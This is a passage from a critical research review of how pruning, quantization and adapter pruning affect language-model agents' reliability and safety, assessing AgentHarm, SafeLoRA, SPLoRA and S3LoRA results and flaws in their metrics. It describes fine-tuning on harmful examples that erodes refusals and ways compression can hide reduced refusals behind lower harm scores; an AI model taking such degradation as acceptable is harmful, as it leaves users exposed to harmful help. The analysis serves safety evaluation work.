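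Developers often accept a compressed model if its perplexity is at most about 1.15 times the original's and its MMLU accuracy doesn't drop much. Some also use a fidelity probe, which feeds random inputs through the original and compressed layers and compares the outputs. Kennedy and Kennedy argue that a model can pass all three checks and still fail their procedure test.

On perplexity, only the lightly truncated Mistral clearly shows this. The paper marks the truncated Qwen as passing too, but its ratio of 1.17 is slightly over the limit. The limit would have caught the failing Llama, and the truncated Llama that stayed within the limit added almost no outside steps. Kennedy and Kennedy acknowledge that the gap in the perplexity check depends on the model. They don't report MMLU scores for the models in the table.

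Their evidence against the fidelity probe comes from another truncated Qwen, in which the probe set how much to truncate each matrix. This model predicted text better than one with a random allocation but still added 0.64 outside steps per query. Beating a random allocation doesn't show that the model's outputs stayed close to the original's.

An appendix extends the argument to curvature, stating that fidelity and curvature signals agree and that both miss the failure. The signals agree only in that they work about equally well for deciding how many bits each matrix gets in quantization. The same appendix reports that the two measurements are nearly unrelated. The claim that curvature misses the failure is untested, because the paper reports no procedure test on a model compressed using curvature.

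All these results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, prompted as base models rather than in their usual chat format. The models list steps without carrying them out, and none of the requests is harmful. The experiment therefore measures reliability, and its good result for pruning doesn't show whether pruned models still refuse harmful requests.

### Old errors, made more often

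In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose instead that compression makes a model repeat its existing errors more often. They quantized tool-calling agents from 16 bits to 4 and ran them on τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, that the agent can't use.

Quantizing Gemma-4-31B lowered its score only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but raised the share of its calls that named a tool it didn't have from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these calls named the customer's tools, and only 3 of the 1,646 used a name that the original model had never tried. The score changed little because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation. When Jang and colleagues rescored the same runs with a limit of two, the quantized agent scored 16.7 points below the original. Most models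 were less affected, and errors rose significantly in only two of ten combinations of model and task type.

They suggest that compression adds a little noise to the model's scores for each possible next token. This noise rarely changes a confident choice but often flips a close one, and the model already made its mistakes on close choices. They expect pruning and low-rank compression to act the same way but didn't test either.

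Noise alone can't easily explain the contrast between truncation and pruning, since both raised perplexity by similar amounts. In the truncated Mistral, though, truncation could still have amplified an error the intact model already made. The truncated model averaged 1.94 outside steps per query across the three seeds, apparently as a raw count, which would put the intact model at about 0.2. Checking whether the intact model had also confused the added steps would help to settle this.

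### Planning and tool use with half the weights removed

Pruning looks much more damaging in ACBench, the agent benchmark of Dong and colleagues. They removed about half the weights and tested tool use with T-Eval, which scores skills such as planning and choosing a tool separately. They also ran Tool-Query, a set of 60 tasks in which an agent looks up information over several turns. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

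| Pruning | Tool use overall | Plans in plain text | Plans in JSON | Tool-Query progress | Tool-Query tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 44.0% | 11 |
| Wanda | 62.3 | 65.3 | 32.6 | 38.8% | 5 |
| SparseGPT | 62.2 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 35.9% | 5 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 53.1 | 63.0 | 33.8 | 11.9% | 0 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 44.6 | 59.2 | 6.1 | 20.4% | 0 |
| Magnitude | 7.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0 |

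After pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT, the model could still write a plan but often failed to carry one out. On WorfBench, which scores written workflows, the pruned models averaged 0.46 with either method, against 0.44 for the intact model. On Tool-Query, they solved fewer than half as many tasks as the intact model, and none when pruned in the 2:4 pattern. Kennedy and Kennedy tested only whether a model could list the steps, and ACBench suggests that a model can keep this ability after losing the ability to carry them out.

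Some of the loss comes from the output format. Wanda pruning halved the planning score in JSON, a strict notation that programs use to read tool calls, but hardly affected plans in plain text. Format may also explain why Mistral-7B's tool-use score unexpectedly rose from 25.7 to 38.1 after Wanda pruning, since its score on JSON plans rose from zero to 70.1. Larger models may also lose less. SparseGPT reduced the score of the larger Qwen2.5-14B only from 77.5 to 77.0.

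Magnitude pruning did almost no harm in Kennedy and Kennedy's test but destroyed Qwen2.5-7B's performance in Dong and colleagues' test. The most likely reason is the amount of pruning. Kennedy and Kennedy chose a level that raised perplexity by at most 29%, whereas Dong and colleagues removed half the weights regardless of the damage. The models and tasks also differed.

### Refusing and failing

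*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that can distinguish agents that refuse harmful tasks from agents that try them and fail. It contains 110 basic harmful tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, and variations on them. Each task requires several calls to tools, which are harmless imitations. The benchmark measures how much of each task the agent completes (the harm score), how often it refuses, and its harm score on the tasks it doesn't refuse. Each harmful task also has a harmless version that requires similar skills.

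Results from two older models show why all of these are necessary. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (75.5% against 85.2%) but had a lower harm score (7.4% against 13.5%). On the tasks each model attempted, Gemini scored 29.3% and Claude 91.0%. Gemini also scored lower on harmless tasks (39.7% against 82.0%), which confirms that it was the less capable agent.

Pruning could produce the same illusion within a single model. The harm score is roughly the share of tasks attempted times the score on those attempts. Suppose an agent refuses half of all harmful tasks and scores 90% on the rest, for a harm score of 45%. If pruning cuts its refusal rate to 25% and its score on attempted tasks to 40%, the harm score falls to 30%. The agent looks safer even though it now attempts 50% more harmful tasks. A better prompt or a simpler tool format could then restore some of its competence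 without restoring its refusals.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a pruned language-model agent on AgentHarm or a similar set of harmful tasks. Refusal rates from pruned chat models are a poor substitute, because a model can refuse less often as an agent than in chat. Even without pruning, GPT-4o refused 72.7% of harmful requests in a chat version of AgentHarm but only 50.0% of the matching agent tasks. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) comes closer by using AgentHarm to study compressed reasoning models, but the compression shortens the models' written reasoning and removes no weights.

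The closest safety test of pruned agents involves robots. In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) pruned models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, setting half the weights to zero. They counted an episode as unsafe if, for example, the robot hit something or exceeded its joint limits.

| Model | Pruning | Tasks completed | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
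| OpenVLA (robot arm) | None | 85.2% | 33.4% |
| OpenVLA (robot arm) | Magnitude | 0% | 46.4% |
| OpenVLA (robot arm) | Wanda | 0% | 51.6% |
| NaVILA (walking robot) | None | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| NaVILA (walking robot) | Magnitude | 0% | 100% |
| NaVILA (walking robot) | Wanda | 0% | 46.0% |

Here, losing competence made the agents more dangerous. Ordering a fake passport takes skill, so an incompetent agent fails at it, but an agent needs no skill to walk into a wall. Pruning could make a software agent safer or more dangerous, since the agent might fail to commit a fraud but might also delete the wrong file while trying to help.

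Jabbour and colleagues reversed much of the damage from pruning without retraining, and safety recovered more fully than competence. Their method subtracts the pruned weights from the originals, keeps the largest singular components of the difference, and adds them back while the model runs. With 500 components per matrix, NaVILA completed 44% of its tasks and had slightly fewer unsafe episodes than before pruning. Across the two robot-arm models, the success rate rose only from 3.6% to 40.4%, but the increase in unsafe episodes caused by pruning shrank from 13.6 percentage points to 1.5.

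Tran Thanh, Doan and colleagues (2026) found in *PruneCheck* that running the agent also matters when choosing what to prune. They tested another family of robot models, each with 24 connections between the part that processes images and text and the part that controls movement, and kept only one connection. Choosing it by Block Influence, a standard score for how much a layer changes its input, worked for only two of eight models, and in one case success fell from 100% to 0%. Choosing it by trial runs in simulation worked for all eight. However, Block Influence was designed for removing layers, not connections, and the trials measured success but not accidents.

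## Pruning the fine-tuning update: SPLoRA and S3LoRA

Adapter pruning deletes parts of a fine-tuning update and leaves the original weights alone, so it can undo damage that fine-tuning did. Two methods, SPLoRA and S3LoRA, choose what to delete by examining the weights, without running the model. SPLoRA sharply reduced unsafe answers from chat models whose training data included harmful examples. S3LoRA is meant for agents that write plans, and its results are much harder to interpret because fine-tuning hadn't raised the measured rate of unsafe plans.

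### Comparing an update with the safety difference

SPLoRA builds on SafeLoRA, a method that Hsu, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Safe LoRA* (2024). Many developers release both a base model, which only predicts text, and a chat model trained from it. SafeLoRA subtracts one from the other, matrix by matrix:

V = W_chat − W_base

The result contains everything that chat training changed, including the effects of safety training. SafeLoRA then checks each adapter update, ΔW = AB, against it:

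1. It projects ΔW onto the directions in V.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between ΔW and its projection, where 1 means that they point the same way.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold, it replaces ΔW with the projection. Otherwise it keeps ΔW.

Hsu and colleagues assume that updates pointing away from V are the ones that damage safety. This is a rough guide, because V also includes what the model learned about conversation from chat training, and an update for a new task could point away from V without damaging safety.

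Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate (ASR), the share of responses without a refusal phrase, from 3.0% to 45.5%. SafeLoRA lowered it to 8.8% by replacing 7 of the 64 adapter updates. The summaries' ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a reference text, fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. Fine-tuning on harmless summaries alone raised ASR to 9.7%, and SafeLoRA lowered that to 3.9%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35% of its updates replaced, and its ASR fell from 20.6% to 10.3%.

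The projection itself is less straightforward than it looks. The standard formula is

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The attention matrices in Llama-2-7B are square. For a square V, the inverse in this formula exists only if V has an inverse, and P is then the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Yet when the model had been trained on harmful examples alone, this projection reduced its average harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.18. The program must therefore have calculated something other than the identity, perhaps because V does not have full rank or because of rounding errors in the inverse.

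Hsu and colleagues mostly used a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. C multiplies each direction by its squared singular value divided by ‖V‖, whereas a true projection either keeps a direction or removes it. Suppose V has 4,096 singular values of 0.1. Then ‖V‖ is 6.4, and C shrinks every direction to 0.16% of its size. So if the chat and base models differ by small amounts, replacing an update ΔW with CΔW nearly deletes it.

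The test with purely harmful training data fits this reading. Hsu and colleagues replaced every update in that test, and the resulting model nearly matched the model before fine-tuning. It scored 1.055 for harmfulness and 6.34 for general usefulness, compared with 1.058 and 6.31 before fine-tuning, and its ASR was the same, at 3.0%. Deleting the whole adapter would have restored the original model exactly. The experiment with summaries is more informative because the model also had a useful skill to keep.

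### How SPLoRA chooses what to delete

SPLoRA, the method of Ao and colleagues, deletes suspicious updates instead of replacing them. It works as follows:

1. It subtracts the base weights from the chat weights and builds the projection P from the difference, using the standard formula.
2. For each adapter update, it calculates the distance d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖. A large distance means that much of the update lies outside the directions that chat training changed.
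3. It converts the distances into scores, called E-DIEM, by subtracting their average and multiplying by a common factor:

   E-DIEM = (s_max − s_min)/IQR × (d − average d)

Here s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest distances, and IQR is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.
4. It deletes the ten updates with the highest scores.

Ao and colleagues put adapters on all four attention matrices in each block. Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks, which makes 128 updates, so deleting ten removes about 8% of them.

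The third step doesn't affect which updates the program deletes. It subtracts the same number from every distance and multiplies each result by the same positive number, so updates with larger distances still get higher scores. Because SPLoRA deletes a fixed number of updates, it could rank them by d directly.

Ao and colleagues report that E-DIEM works better than the original DIEM formula, which subtracts a theoretical average instead of the observed one. On Llama-2, ASR was 6.9% with E-DIEM and 7.0% with DIEM, and ROUGE was 30.9 with E-DIEM and 30.3 with DIEM. But all the attention matrices in this model have the same size, so the two published formulas rank them in the same order. If the code followed these formulas, the small differences in the results come from variation between runs.

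Unlike SafeLoRA's cosine similarity, d also grows with the size of the update, because doubling ΔW doubles the distance. If the program used something like the faster formula, PΔW would be close to zero and SPLoRA would mainly delete the largest updates. This may be what happened, since replacing the ten chosen updates with their projections gave nearly the same ASR on Llama-2 as deleting them (6.7% against 6.9%). The paper doesn't compare SPLoRA with deleting the ten largest updates or ten random ones, so we can't tell how much the projection contributes.

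### Results after training on harmful examples

The main test used 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples as training data, the same kind of data as SafeLoRA's. The table shows each model's ASR.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With SafeLoRA | With SPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5.2% | 25.3% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
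| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 6.6% | 23.5% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 9.3% | 70.5% | 33.6% | 25.6% |

SPLoRA undid about 92% of the rise in unsafe answers on LLaMA-2 and 73% on Gemma, though Gemma still gave nearly three times as many as before fine-tuning. The models kept their new skill after pruning, with LLaMA-2's ROUGE score going from 31.0 to 30.9 and Gemma's from 32.6 to 34.3. The harmfulness scores GPT-4 assigned also fell, from 3.21 to 1.23 for LLaMA-2 and from 3.92 to 1.98 for Gemma, so the evidence of improvement doesn't come only from counting refusal phrases.

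On LLaMA-2, most of the benefit came from the first five deletions, which lowered ASR to 7.9%. Deleting ten updates gave 6.9%, but deleting 15 gave 7.6% and deleting 20 gave 8.6%. Deleting all 128 would restore the original model and its 5.2% ASR, so ASR doesn't fall steadily as more updates are deleted. A model with part of its adapter deleted can have an ASR outside the range between the original and fully fine-tuned models, though variation between runs could also explain differences of this size.

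A second test used 1,000 general Alpaca instructions. When LLaMA-2 was trained on these plus the 100 harmful examples, SPLoRA reduced its ASR from 80.8% to 7.2%. Without the harmful examples, SPLoRA reduced it from 25.2% to 4.6%. Training without them is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, where the developer doesn't intend any harm.

Two details make the Alpaca figures less certain. The same untuned LLaMA-2 has an ASR of 15.5% here but 5.2% in the dialogue experiment, so the experiments must have used different prompts or scored them differently. The paper also reports a harmfulness score of 0.79 for the model pruned after harmless training, although the scale starts at 1.

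Ao and colleagues report that SPLoRA also makes the model about 12% faster. LLaMA-2 took 994 seconds to process 1,500 test cases after pruning, compared with 1,131 for the original pretrained model. But the original has no adapter, so the pruned model should need at least as much computation per token. The speedup more likely comes from shorter answers.

### The 2025 version of S3LoRA

SafeLoRA and SPLoRA need both the base and the chat weights, which some developers don't release. Ao and Rumchurn also note that a model may go through several rounds of fine-tuning before it becomes an agent, and the difference between the original base and chat weights may then be a poor indicator of its current safety. S3LoRA (2025) therefore uses only the adapter. It scores each update by its spectral concentration (the largest singular value divided by the sum of all singular values) and deletes the ten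 updates with the highest scores.

The paper calculates the singular values by a special procedure, magnitude-aware spherically normalized SVD (MAS-SVD):

1. It divides each row of ΔW by its length, then does the same to each column of the result. This keeps a few unusually large rows or columns from dominating.
2. It performs a singular value decomposition of the row-normalised matrix and of the fully normalised one, and collects their main directions as candidates.
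3. It finds the pair of candidate directions, and the multiplier, that best fit the original ΔW. It subtracts that piece and repeats the search on what remains.
4. It adds up the pieces and calculates the singular values σ of the sum.
5. It multiplies every singular value by the average length of ΔW's rows, r, and the average length of its columns, c.

Ao and Rumchurn describe the last step as restoring information about the size of the update, which is why the name includes "magnitude-aware". But the score is a ratio, and the step multiplies its top and bottom by the same number. Write m for r × c and ε for the constant of 0.000001 that prevents division by zero. The score is then

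mσ₁ / (mσ₁ + mσ₂ + … + ε) = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + ε/m)

The factor m cancels out of the score except in the term with ε, so the rescaling matters only for extremely small updates. An update with singular values 3 and 1 scores 0.75 without rescaling and 0.74998 with m = 0.01. If the rescaled singular values add up to 0.0001, ε lowers the score by about 1%. Otherwise, an update can be a thousand times larger than another and receive the same score.

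The rescaling also wasn't needed to recover the update's size, because Step 3 fits the pieces to ΔW in its original units and the singular values already reflect that size. Doubling ΔW doubles the singular values as well as r and c, so the rescaled values become eight times as large before the ratio cancels the change.

Because of this cancellation, the 2025 score depends on an update's shape and almost not at all on its size. A tiny update that acts in one direction would rank above a large one that acts in several, even if the large one did all the damage. The scores were also close together (on LLaMA-2, the fifth-highest was 0.44 and the twentieth-highest 0.39), so small errors in the calculation could change which ten updates the program deletes.

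### The 2026 version adds size

In a 2026 workshop paper that is also called *S³LoRA*, Ao, Ehsan and Ramchurn (the earlier paper spells the last name Rumchurn) changed the score to a product:

score = size × orthogonality × concentration

- **Size** is the norm of ΔW, the furthest that the update can move an input of length 1.
- **Orthogonality** is the share of the update's squared entries that lies outside the eight main input directions of the original matrix W0.
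- **Concentration** is the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of the eight largest squared singular values.

The size term makes the score depend on magnitude, which the rescaling failed to do. The rescaling is still in the procedure and still cancels within the concentration term. The new score needs W0 as well as the adapter, but anyone who runs a model with a separate adapter already has W0. The method still doesn't require a base model in addition to the chat model.

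The orthogonality term may hardly vary between updates. The attention matrices in LLaMA-2-7B have 4,096 input directions, and the eight main ones are only 0.2% of these, so an update in random directions would have an orthogonality of about 0.998. The term can lower a score noticeably only if the update lies largely in those eight directions.

The paper also doesn't discuss a change to the formula for concentration. The 2025 version measured the concentration of the update, ΔW, while the 2026 version measures the concentration of W, the sum of the original weights and the update. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the concentration of W would be nearly the same before and after. The 2026 score would then be roughly the size of the update multiplied by a number fixed before fine-tuning. This matters for the claim that sharp updates are dangerous, because the term that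 gives the method its name would mostly describe the original model.

### Pruning agents that write plans

The main experiments with S3LoRA use plans from ReWOO, a system that Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) described in *ReWOO*. A planner writes out every step before any tool runs, a worker makes the tool calls, and a solver combines the results into an answer. To train a small planner, Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 4,000 plans for questions from two trivia collections, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and kept the roughly 2,000 that led to correct answers.

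These are ordinary requests, such as finding out who created the comic book behind a film in which a particular actor appeared. The plan for that request is to look up the actor on Wikipedia, ask a language model to name the comic, look up the film and ask who made the comic. Data of this kind contains no harmful requests and no examples of a model complying with them.

Ao, Ehsan and Ramchurn fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on 80% of the plans and kept the rest for testing. They averaged their results over three training runs. The table includes their comparisons with other ways of choosing what to delete.

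| Adapter updates deleted | ASR | Harmfulness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.65% | 2.42 | 21.1 |
| None | 3.12% | 2.41 | 74.3 |
| Ten, by S3LoRA's score | 2.14% | 1.38 | 73.2 |
| Ten, by size alone | 2.78% | 1.86 | 70.2 |
| Ten, at random | 2.87% | 1.56 | 74.5 |
| Twenty, by S3LoRA's score | 3.02% | 1.82 | 71.5 |
| Twenty, at random | 3.45% | 2.41 | 69.4 |

SPLoRA had an ASR of 2.54% in the same experiment, and SafeLoRA had 2.43%. Pruning by S3LoRA's score did little harm to the complete system. With a GPT model as the solver, the system answered 66.8% of HotpotQA questions after pruning, up from 65.5%, and 77.5% of TriviaQA questions, down from 78.7%.

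Fine-tuning lowered ASR here from 3.65% to 3.12% and left the harmfulness score almost unchanged, although the paper describes fine-tuning as gaining usefulness at the cost of safety. ASR also fell with a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from 2.98% to 2.56%. In the 2025 paper, fine-tuning with AgentInstruct, a set of about 1,900 agent runs on six kinds of task, lowered ASR from 22.1% to 21.2%. Hahm and colleagues, by contrast, found large increases in harmful actions after agent fine-tuning, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

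Deleting the whole adapter would return the model to an ASR of 3.65%, which is higher than the fine-tuned model's rate. S3LoRA instead lowered the fine-tuned model's rate to 2.14%, so the drop can't simply be the return of refusals that fine-tuning had suppressed. In the SPLoRA experiments on dialogue summaries, by contrast, LLaMA-2's rate after pruning was between the original model's and the fine-tuned model's, as one would expect if pruning had reversed some of the damage.

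The random deletions support the same conclusion. Removing 20 random updates brought ASR to 3.45% and the harmfulness score to 2.41, close to the original model's 3.65% and 2.42. Yet the model kept most of its planning skill, with a ROUGE score of 69.4 against the original's 21.1. If these measures reflect safety, deleting more of the adapter moved the model back toward the original, which was less safe.

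Choosing updates by S3LoRA's score made more difference to ASR than to the harmfulness score. Deleting ten random updates achieved about a quarter of the ASR improvement that S3LoRA's choice did, and deleting the ten largest achieved about a third. On the harmfulness score, random deletion achieved more than four fifths of the improvement. Deleting only five random updates gave a harmfulness score of 1.12, better than any version of S3LoRA in the comparison, and deleting ten gave a slightly higher ROUGE score than S3LoRA. These results, from Ao, Ehsan and Ramchurn's table, contradict their conclusion that random pruning is consistently worse on both safety and usefulness.

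S3LoRA doesn't clearly outperform SPLoRA on other models and data. SPLoRA had a lower attack success rate on the DeepSeek model (2.17% against 2.24%) and on AgentInstruct (15.7% against 16.3%), but S3LoRA had a lower harmfulness score in both cases.

### A difference of about four plans

The planner rates are so low that a handful of plans could decide the comparison. Hugging Face's *ReWOO-ALM* page, which hosts the data, lists about 2,040 plans, so a 20% test set has about 408. If ASR is the share of those plans that the program flagged, each plan counts for a quarter of a percentage point:

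| Updates deleted | ASR | Plans flagged, of 408 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.65% | 15 |
| None | 3.12% | 13 |
| Ten, at random | 2.87% | 12 |
| Ten, by size alone | 2.78% | 11 |
| Ten, by S3LoRA's score | 2.14% | 9 |

S3LoRA would then have reduced the number of flagged plans by four, three more than random deletion did. A rate of 3% measured on 408 plans has a standard error of about 0.8 points from chance alone, nearly as large as the whole improvement. The paper reports standard deviations of at most 0.3 points, but these measure variation between training runs, not how much the rates would change with a different set of plans.

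It isn't certain that ASR uses this test set, because the paper describes the split but doesn't explicitly state which plans the rate counts. It also mentions prompt templates adapted from two agent safety benchmarks, AgentHarm and SafeAgentBench, which could be harmful requests for the planner or instructions for the grader. The reported rates give some reason for doubt too. Over three runs on 408 plans, 44 flags would give 3.59% and 45 would give 3.68%, so no whole number of flags produces the reported 3.65%. The rates of 3.12% and 2.14% don't fit either. The researchers may have averaged over risk categories or used other prompts. Either way, the paper doesn't give the counts needed to judge whether differences of less than one point are real.

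### Words that count as an attack

For planning tasks, the 2026 paper counts a plan as unsafe if it contains words or phrases from a list of triggers, rather than if it lacks a refusal. The triggers are sorted into categories such as privacy, fraud and physical harm, and many of them are common in harmless plans. The privacy lists include "address", "birth date", "extract", "reveal" and "secret", and other lists include "kill", "attack", "spy" and "options".

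Harmless plans for answering trivia questions can easily trigger such a list. A plan to find out who delivered the Gettysburg Address contains "address", and one about the author of *To Kill a Mockingbird* contains "kill". A plan to find out which of two actors is older may include a search for a birth date. Xu and colleagues even describe a typical plan as looking up a person and then using a language model to extract the person's age.

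The trigger list could also miss harmful plans. A plan to order a passport in someone else's name, or to send a colleague a hundred insulting messages, might contain none of the listed phrases. The list could also misclassify refusals. A model that declines to help with a bomb will probably use the word "bomb", so the trigger list would count the refusal as a successful attack, while a search for refusal phrases would count it as safe.

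Word choice could therefore explain some of the differences in ASR. Fine-tuned planners write in a narrow style, with short steps such as searching for more information about a person. The original chat model's low ROUGE score suggests that it writes much more varied text, which gives it more chances to use a trigger word. Pruning also changes the wording of plans. A drop of one percentage point could reflect fewer harmful plans or just fewer uses of words like "address", and we can't tell which from the published rates.

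In the 2025 paper, Ao and Rumchurn describe a different rule for the same task, under which an attack succeeds if the response lacks refusal phrases. Nearly every ordinary trivia plan would then count as a successful attack, because a planner has no reason to refuse a trivia question. Their rate of 3.65% for the untuned model is possible only if the test used harmful requests or a different rule. The 2026 paper reports the same rate for that model under the trigger-word rule, and the two papers' rates also match for two other agent models, AgentLM (2.93%) and Agent-FLAN (2.85%). Either the earlier description of the scoring is wrong, or the later paper reused figures from a different measure.

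The harmfulness score should be less sensitive to individual words, since a language model reads the whole plan. In the 2026 paper, GPT-5 grades the plan without seeing the request or the name of the method. This prevents it from favouring a method, but an ambiguous plan is harder to judge without the request. The printed instructions specify a verdict of safe or unsafe, but not how to convert it into a grade from 1 to 5.

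The scores also changed unevenly between the papers. The grader changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet AgentLM and Agent-FLAN kept the same harmfulness scores. On dialogue summaries, the score for ordinary fine-tuning rose from 1.38 to 3.14, while those for SafeLoRA and SPLoRA stayed at 1.23 and 1.12. The safety methods therefore appear more beneficial in the 2026 paper mostly because the score for ordinary fine-tuning rose.

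A more direct test would give the planner harmful tasks and check its responses. The test would compare the original model, the fully fine-tuned model, and versions with the same number of updates deleted by score, by size and at random. Human readers could then check the flagged plans. Ao, Ehsan and Ramchurn acknowledge that they used neither human evaluation nor a dedicated set of jailbreaks.

### Figures that don't agree

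Some of the published figures also conflict. One table in the 2026 paper compares MAS-SVD with plain SVD and SpSVD, an earlier method that also normalises the matrix. It gives S3LoRA an ASR of 1.38% on the planning data, but the main table gives 2.14%. The main table lists 1.38 as the harmfulness score, so the comparison may use that number by mistake. If 2.14% is correct, plain SVD and SpSVD had lower ASRs, at 1.42% and 1.56%, and the table no longer supports using MAS-SVD.

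Those two competing rates are the same as in the 2025 paper, even though the 2026 models trained for 30 passes over the data instead of 5. The table's other figures for SVD and SpSVD all differ from the 2025 figures by whole numbers. For example, plain SVD's ROUGE score on the planning data rose from 67.23 to 72.23, and its ASR on dialogue summaries rose from 6.03% to 7.03%. All twelve figures therefore have the same decimals in both papers, which would be extremely unlikely if they came from separate measurements. The later paper doesn't explain the match.

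There is a similar overlap between the 2025 S3LoRA paper and the SPLoRA paper. Both evaluate a fine-tuned model's dialogue summaries using ROUGE and METEOR, which score how closely a summary matches a reference. The S3LoRA paper attributes the matching scores to Gemma-7B-it, while the SPLoRA paper attributes them to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

| SPLoRA paper, LLaMA-3-8B | ROUGE | METEOR | S3LoRA paper, Gemma-7B | ROUGE | METEOR |
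|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 35.35 | 43.31 | LoRA | 35.35 | 43.31 |
| Vaccine | 36.24 | 43.34 | Vaccine | 36.24 | 43.21 |
| SafeLoRA | 36.03 | 44.28 | SafeLoRA | 36.03 | 44.82 |
| SRLoRA | 36.91 | 44.96 | SPLoRA | 36.91 | 44.96 |
| SPLoRA | 37.82 | 44.73 | S3LoRA | 37.82 | 44.73 |

SRLoRA is the variant that replaces updates with their projections, and Vaccine is a defence that changes the training before fine-tuning. The two papers report identical values for all five ROUGE scores and three of the five METEOR scores. The last two rows have matching figures but different method names. The safety figures differ, with ordinary fine-tuning having an ASR of 23.5% in the SPLoRA paper and 20.2% in the S3LoRA paper.

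The SPLoRA paper's LLaMA-3-8B figures are the same in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* as in Ao and colleagues' preprint. The journal version also reports separate results for Gemma, with ROUGE scores between 32.6 and 34.3. The 2026 S3LoRA paper repeats the ROUGE and METEOR scores for LoRA, SafeLoRA and SPLoRA but labels them as Gemma's, and it slightly changes the scores for S3LoRA, to 37.79 and 44.56.

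One of the tables may name the wrong model, but none of the papers addresses the overlap. Until the researchers clarify it, S3LoRA's dialogue results are poor evidence that the method works on another model, and the case for S3LoRA depends mainly on the small differences in the planner experiment.

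## Curvature as a guide to which weights can be removed

S3LoRA scores fine-tuning updates without calculating a loss. An older approach uses the curvature of a loss to estimate how much deleting each weight would raise that loss, then deletes the weights with the lowest estimates. These estimates can be accurate, but only for the loss used to compute them. In ordinary pruning, that loss is calculated on general text or images, not on refusals.

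### Half the curvature times the weight squared

One could find the cheapest weight to remove by deleting each weight in turn and measuring the loss again, but this takes far too long for a network of useful size. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, derived a shortcut from a Taylor series, which approximates the loss near the current weights. If each weight i changes by δᵢ, the loss changes by approximately

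Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i and hᵢᵢ is its curvature. The last sum runs over pairs of different weights, and hᵢⱼ measures how they interact. Three assumptions simplify the formula:

1. Training has reached a minimum of the loss, so every slope is zero and the first sum disappears.
2. Weights don't interact, so the last sum disappears and the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs.
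3. The loss is close to quadratic, so the series needs no further terms.

Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, which leaves

cost = ½hw²

The second assumption makes the calculation practical. It leaves only the curvature along each individual weight to find, and finding all of these values takes about as much computation as one gradient. Le Cun and colleagues' network had about 2,600 adjustable weights, so its full Hessian had millions of entries. For a model with seven billion weights, the full Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

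Le Cun and colleagues tested the rule on a network that reads handwritten digits. Starting with the weights whose deletion was estimated to raise the loss least increased the loss much less than starting with the smallest weights. The predicted rise matched the actual one for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights, and then fell short of it. They attribute the shortfall to interactions between weights, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to the quadratic approximation, which gets worse once the program starts deleting larger weights.

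For example, suppose two weights both equal 1, each has a curvature of 1, and their interaction is 0.9. The rule predicts that deleting both increases the loss by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. With the interaction included, the increase is ½(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.9.

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the interactions. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight and adjusts all the others to compensate, at a cost of

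w² / (2[H⁻¹]qq)

where [H⁻¹]qq is the deleted weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of the Hessian. In the example, deleting the first weight alone costs 0.5, but raising the second from 1 to 1.9 at the same time cuts the cost to 0.095.

Interactions can also change which weight to delete. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network on XOR, a task where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each picked a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still do the task, and retraining didn't fix the other two. The simpler methods did pick a correct weight from some other starting points. But Hassibi and Stork found strong interactions in every problem they examined, so the second assumption was wrong each time.

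Frantar and Alistarh's SparseGPT keeps Optimal Brain Surgeon's formulas for how much removing a weight raises the loss and how to adjust the remaining weights, but it applies them to a different loss, the squared error in a single layer's output. The other two assumptions then hold, because squared error in a linear layer is exactly quadratic in the weights, and the intact layer is at a minimum, with zero error. The formulas are therefore exact for removing one weight from a row, although SparseGPT still has to approximate when it removes many.

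Changing the loss makes the method practical for models as large as OPT-175B. Newer methods such as *Thanos* (2025) still use *Optimal Brain Surgeon*'s formulas, and *S$^3$* (2026) extends them to whole blocks of weights. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) describes another way to avoid the full Hessian, which is to estimate curvature from the Fisher matrix and keep only its diagonal or small blocks.

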